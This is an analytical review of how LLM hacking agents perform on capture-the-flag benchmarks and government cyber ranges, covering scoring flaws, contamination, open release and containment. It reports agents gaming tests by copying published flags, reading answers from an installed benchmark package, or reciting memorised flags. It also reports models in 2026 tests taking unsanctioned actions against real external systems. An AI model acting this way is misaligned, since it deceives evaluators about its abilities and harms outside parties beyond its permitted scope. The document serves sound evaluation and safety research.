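Udeshi and colleagues ran D-CIPHER and the baseline on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet version dated October 2024, but copied EnIGMA's solve rates from the EnIGMA paper. EnIGMA first appeared in September 2024, so it was using an older model unless the copied figures come from a later revision of that paper. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) nevertheless calls the two systems' scores directly comparable, and credits the 5.5-point gap to D-CIPHER's division of work among three agents.

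The baseline's results support the same conclusion. With the October version of Claude, this simple framework from 2024 nearly matched EnIGMA on NYU CTF Bench. On 50 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges from the training site HackTheBox, it scored 38%, compared with 26% for EnIGMA and 44% for D-CIPHER. A newer model is the simpler explanation for the baseline's lead over EnIGMA, though EnIGMA's tools could have hindered Claude on these challenges. With GPT-4 Turbo, EnIGMA beat the baseline on HackTheBox challenges by 18.4% to 10.0%.

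GPT-4 Turbo allows a fairer comparison on NYU CTF Bench as well. It is the only one of the three models for which the version in the D-CIPHER tests already existed when EnIGMA appeared:

| Model (version in the D-CIPHER tests) | Rerun baseline | EnIGMA (copied) | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 6.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 13.0% | 13.5% | 19.0% |

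Here D-CIPHER has no lead over EnIGMA. It is possible, though, that GPT-4 Turbo was too weak to benefit from a planner.

A fair test would run EnIGMA and D-CIPHER on the same version of a model. An outside group has at least run different models on one framework. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues used EnIGMA+ in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). EnIGMA+ is a modified EnIGMA with a simpler summariser and a limit of 40 rounds per run instead of $3. *Cyber-Zero*, by the same group, reports EnIGMA+ results for InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench combined. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2% of the challenges and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.3%, so changing the model alone added six points. These averages include the easy InterCode-CTF challenges, so they can't be compared with D-CIPHER's 19.0%.

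The best evidence that the framework itself improved results is therefore D-CIPHER's lead over the rerun baseline, which used the same model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lead was 12 challenges, or 18 when D-CIPHER ran without its auto-prompter. Part of the lead may come from D-CIPHER doing more work on each challenge. It allows the planner 30 rounds and each executor 100, and the paper doesn't report the baseline's cost, which would indicate how much work it did. D-CIPHER's scoring is also generous, because it counts a challenge as solved if the flag appears anywhere in the agents' conversation, even if the planner never submits it.

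The choice of model mattered somewhat more than the choice of agent system. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 7 points with the baseline and 8.5 with D-CIPHER. Switching from the baseline to D-CIPHER added 6 points with Claude, 4.5 with GPT-4o and only half a point with GPT-4 Turbo. A good planner did not make up for weak executors. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku carried out the tasks, D-CIPHER scored 13.0%, the same as the baseline with Sonnet alone.

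Turtayev and colleagues found a similar pattern on easier challenges. Their agent solved ten fewer challenges when a smaller model handled its reasoning and commands, while no single change to the framework reduced the total by more than eight. More recently, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared four frameworks on 33 Cybench challenges. Their solve rates were within five percentage points of each other, a difference of less than two challenges, but their costs varied widely. The choice of framework may now matter more for the cost of a solution than for whether the agent finds one.

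### CTFTiny: a smaller benchmark

Because running 200 challenges for every change of settings is expensive, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, selected 50 of them for a smaller benchmark, CTFTiny. They measured difficulty by counting how many of 12 earlier configurations of D-CIPHER and CRAKEN had solved each challenge, and chose a mixture that was neither trivial nor impossibly hard. They label six challenges very easy, 11 easy, 12 moderate and 21 hard, where "hard" means that at most three of the 12 configurations had succeeded.

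They then ran D-CIPHER with seven newer models, giving each one attempt per challenge. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 of the 50 challenges. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

The 22% and 76% scores are not directly comparable, because CTFTiny is easier than the full benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA, D-CIPHER and CRAKEN had together solved 51 of the full 200 challenges. CTFTiny contains 43 of those 51 and only seven others, so it leaves out nearly all the challenges that none of these agents had solved. In the same framework, the same version of GPT-4.1 scored 13.5% on the full benchmark and 40% on CTFTiny.

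A better comparison for Claude Sonnet 4 is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 50 challenges. The appendix of the CRAKEN paper shows that D-CIPHER solved 30 of them, or 60%, with the older model. This figure is probably a little high, because the challenges were chosen partly based on such successes. The newer model seems better by about 16 points, rather than 54.

The 76% figure is also uncertain. The paper's appendix breaks down the results by category for different settings, and for the default settings those numbers add up to 33 solves instead of 38. This affects the paper's advice on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Shao and colleagues recommend a high temperature because Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most challenges, 38, at the highest value they tried. In the appendix, the model solved 33 at both the highest and lowest temperatures.

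### CTFJudge: credit for partial progress

A solve rate treats an agent that fails at the last step like one that never understood the problem. CTFJudge, from the same paper, uses a language model to grade the attempt. One call to the model turns a human expert's write-up into a list of steps, and another does the same for the log of the agent's run. A third compares the two lists and scores the agent on six factors:

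- understanding of the vulnerability
- thoroughness in gathering information
- method of exploitation
- technical accuracy
- efficiency
- adaptability

The CTF Competency Index is a weighted sum of these scores:

$$\mathrm{CCI}(T,G) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i F_i(T,G), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i = 1$$

$T$ is the summary of the agent's run, $G$ is the summary of the expert's solution, and $F_i$ is the score on factor $i$. Every factor has the same weight, $w_i = 1/6$, so the index is the average of the six scores.

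Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest index and solved the most challenges. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is from the same company and may have favoured a familiar style. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average index than Gemini 2.5 Flash despite solving eight fewer challenges. The paper suggests that Pro reasons in a more structured way while Flash relies more on brute force. However, the index measures resemblance to one expert's solution, so an agent can lose points for reaching the flag by another route, or score well with a tidy approach that never reaches it.

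In the QR-code challenge, for example, DeepSeek V3 turned the numbers into an image but gave up after failing to get any software to scan it. CTFJudge scored the attempt 0.75 on every factor, including adaptability. The paper attributes the failure to the restricted test environment, but both Gemini models found the flag in the same test.

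## What the scores mean for risk and policy in 2026

A solve rate counts flags, but an agent can get a flag without breaking into anything. It may reproduce a published solution it has memorized, find one online, or come across a flag left in plain view. Studies from 2026 document all three, so the scores need checking before anyone uses them to measure danger.

### Old challenges and live contests

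Contestants have published solutions to many of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, avoided published solutions by entering agents in live contests. All the agents share one team account, but each sees only its own progress. A program between the agents and the contest server forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely affect the human teams' rankings.

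Lee and colleagues ran EnIGMA and D-CIPHER on five contests in 2025 and on 180 challenges from the benchmark. The agents had three attempts at each challenge and about $3 per attempt.

| Model | Agent | Live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
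| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Contamination could explain why the agents did more than twice as well on the old challenges, but the live ones may also have been harder. The two sets were broadly comparable according to the difficulty weights on CTFtime, a site that tracks these contests. However, each weight describes a whole contest rather than a single challenge, and the authors call it a coarse guide. It is not known how much of the eight-point gap comes from contamination and how much from difficulty.

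Lee and colleagues also told D-CIPHER to ignore any prior knowledge of a challenge and rely on its own reasoning. With this instruction, D-CIPHER solved 35 of 360 challenges using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together, down from 49. They conclude that much of its success comes from contamination, but the evidence is weak. The drop is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the two scores are independent, and the instruction may have made the models less likely to use ordinary security knowledge.

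The evidence from web search is stronger. Giving D-CIPHER a search tool raised its average on the benchmark from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solves across the three models. The logs contain 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In one run it installed the benchmark's software package, which gives access to every flag, and read the answer from it.

These experiments also compare EnIGMA and D-CIPHER on the same models, which the 2025 papers did not do. EnIGMA scored higher on the benchmark with all three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER scored far below the 19.0% that Udeshi and colleagues had reported, despite having three attempts instead of one. The comparison doesn't settle which design is better, because Lee and colleagues adapted both agents to their own system and D-CIPHER had more technical failures there. But it weakens the case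 that D-CIPHER's planner gave it an advantage over EnIGMA.

### How agents got their flags

Shafique is a co-author of a study that checks individual runs. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, analysed 1,435 D-CIPHER runs by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The 240 challenges came from four benchmarks, one of which was CTFTiny. The analysis has four steps:

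1. Software merges the logs of the planner and its executors into one sequence of actions and results.
2. A language model labels each step and looks for the first action that really exploits the target.
3. The software finds where the flag first appears.
4. If the target revealed the flag after an exploit, the run counts as an executed attack. If the flag appears only in the agent's reasoning, a person decides whether the agent worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

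Security researchers rejudged 92 of the runs without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "executed attack" verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had come from the target without a demonstrated attack.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. They obtained 72.9% of these by executing an attack and 10.9% by valid deduction, in which the agent worked out the flag without a supporting result from the target. The remaining 16.2%, about 171 flags, came from neither. In 151 of these cases the challenge had exposed the flag, and only 17 involved memory or an outside source. In one of those 17, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, but called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag.

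If only executed attacks count, each model's score falls by about 17 to 23 percentage points. This standard is too strict for some challenges, because working out a flag from a program's code is a legitimate solution in reverse engineering. If flags deduced this way also count, about 84% of the flags are supported. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench, and the benchmark affected the correction much more than the model did.

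The low count for memory and outside sources offers limited reassurance, because the method detects memory only when the flag itself comes from memory. If an agent remembers a published solution and carries it out, the run counts as an executed attack. Only tests on new challenges can rule this out.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which Shafique also co-wrote, describes contests in which people must provide similar evidence. Teams in the CSAW contest for language models must submit their conversations or agent logs, and they get no credit for a flag if those records don't show how they found it. One invalid script carried out most of a cryptography solution correctly, then printed a flag that was already typed into the code.

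The main 2025 event had 16 challenges and 22 teams with valid entries. The 17 teams that steered a model by hand solved 2.7 challenges on average. The two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both approaches averaged 7.7. The last two groups are small, and teams that can build an agent probably already know more about security, so these averages don't show how much the agents contributed.

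### What models could do by December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on CTF tasks and on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level CTF tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. OpenAI soon had a comparable model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks.

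AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three out of ten attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version finished it in six out of ten attempts and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three out of ten.

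AISI then built harder ranges, and on December 1 it published results for the hardest, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not necessarily succeed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

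Results also depend on how much computing a model may use. AISI measures this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed runs with up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 CTF tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones. They measured whether success was still rising at the limit, $B$:

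$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y(B)$ is the average score, in percent, with a budget of $B$ tokens, so $g$ is the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens at the current pace. They treat a model as still improving if $g$ is at least 1. All ten models met this standard on the CTF tasks, and three of five met it on The Last Ones.

The standard is low, however, because the last doubling of the budget has to add only 0.3 points. With five runs at each of 71 tasks, two extra solves are enough. The result shows that none of the models had clearly reached its limit on the CTF tasks, but it doesn't show that another doubling would help much.

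### From a CTF score to a real attack

A CTF challenge usually gives the agent one target that is known to have a weakness, while a real attacker first has to find such a target. Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026), including Shafique, tried to measure this step in *CTFExplorer*. They put 40 vulnerable web services on one machine. An agent scans the machine for services, and the framework sends a chain of short-lived agents to each service found. Each agent passes its findings to the next, and a critic can step in after three agents have failed.

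| Model | Correct flags (of 40) | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 |

A separate test had five flags across two challenges, where the agent could reach some services only after breaking into another. No model found more than two of the flags.

These scores are low, but they don't show that choosing targets is what made the test hard. To show that, Rani and colleagues would also need to run the same models on the 40 services one at a time. Their framework does much of the choosing by sending agents to every service it finds. All 40 services had a weakness, so the agents never had to recognise a service that wasn't worth attacking.

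Real attacks also take longer than most CTF challenges. The Last Ones tests longer attacks, and models can now finish it. But AISI's earlier ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, and they have no active defenders. An agent also is not penalized for setting off alerts, although in a real company an alert in the first hour could end the attack. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but according to Thesis9 no security team was watching there either. How these models would do against people trying to stop them is still unknown.

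CTF scores can also understate what a model can do, so a low score under a tight budget is poor evidence that a model is safe. Shafique and his co-authors often stop an attempt at $3, and a well-funded attacker could spend far more. AISI limits some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it warns that this limit and its simple agent framework lower the scores. GPT-5.5 always solved five of AISI's six longest CTF-style tasks under the limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Technical faults can also lower scores, as when Milner and colleagues' agents could not reach their targets.

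### Misuse and open release

Shao and colleagues wrote in their 2024 benchmark paper that misuse is a real risk, since the ability to solve these challenges could also help an attacker. They released the benchmark and its framework anyway, arguing that open tools help defenders. They also reported that the models never refused to attempt a challenge.

Companies have since made their models stricter. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses most disallowed cyber requests in the company's tests. But a company can't enforce refusals on an open-weight model, which people can download and modify. In 2025 open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

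The main argument against open release is that nobody can take a tool back once it is public. An agent framework also becomes more capable whenever someone connects it to a better model. D-CIPHER solved 60% of CTFTiny with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the six newer models in Milner and colleagues' study, the median flag recovery rate on the same benchmark was 86%. Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders, because they need only one unpatched system, while defenders have to protect every system.

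The authors' reply, that defenders benefit from open tools, is most convincing for the benchmark. Its challenges come from past student contests, so solving one doesn't give access to a real system. For the frameworks, the strength of the reply depends on how much they improve the model's performance. The 2026 comparison on Cybench found little difference in solve rates between four frameworks. If that holds more widely, withholding one framework would barely slow an attacker, and publishing it wouldn't help defenders much. It would then matter much more who can use the strongest models and what safeguards those models have.

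Another drawback of open release is that agents can find the answers. A private set of new challenges would prevent this, but other researchers could not check the results.

Shafique does not appear to have discussed AI risk or policy in any public talk or interview. The papers give the shared position of many authors, and he may not hold every part of it equally strongly.

### Containment

D-CIPHER's test container could reach the internet. In one of Milner and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to its target, so it copied the flag from a published solution in the contest organisers' public code repository. This made the result invalid but harmed nobody.

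Other tests in 2026 had more serious consequences. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models entered other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. In Anthropic's three incidents, the prompt described the test as an offline simulation, but the third-party CTF environment had live internet access. Siddik concludes that security depends on the test environment as well as the model's behaviour.

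AISI had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the agents' sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Investigators found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

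That month 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They ask organisations to isolate models with hacking abilities by default, starting by disconnecting them from the internet. They also want an international body to set standards for tests that need more access. Organisations would report containment failures to this body and eventually make them public. They argue that better containment and more predictable models are both necessary. The incidents at Anthropic show the need for containment, since models without an internet connection could not have reached those outside systems.

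A benchmark like NYU CTF Bench should be easy to isolate. The challenge servers can run on a private network, as they did in 2024, and the framework needs an outside connection only if a company hosts the model. Blocking all other connections would also stop agents from downloading answers, which would make the scores more reliable. Live contests are harder to isolate because the agent has to reach someone else's server. A filter could block every other address, but that server would still be exposed to the agent.
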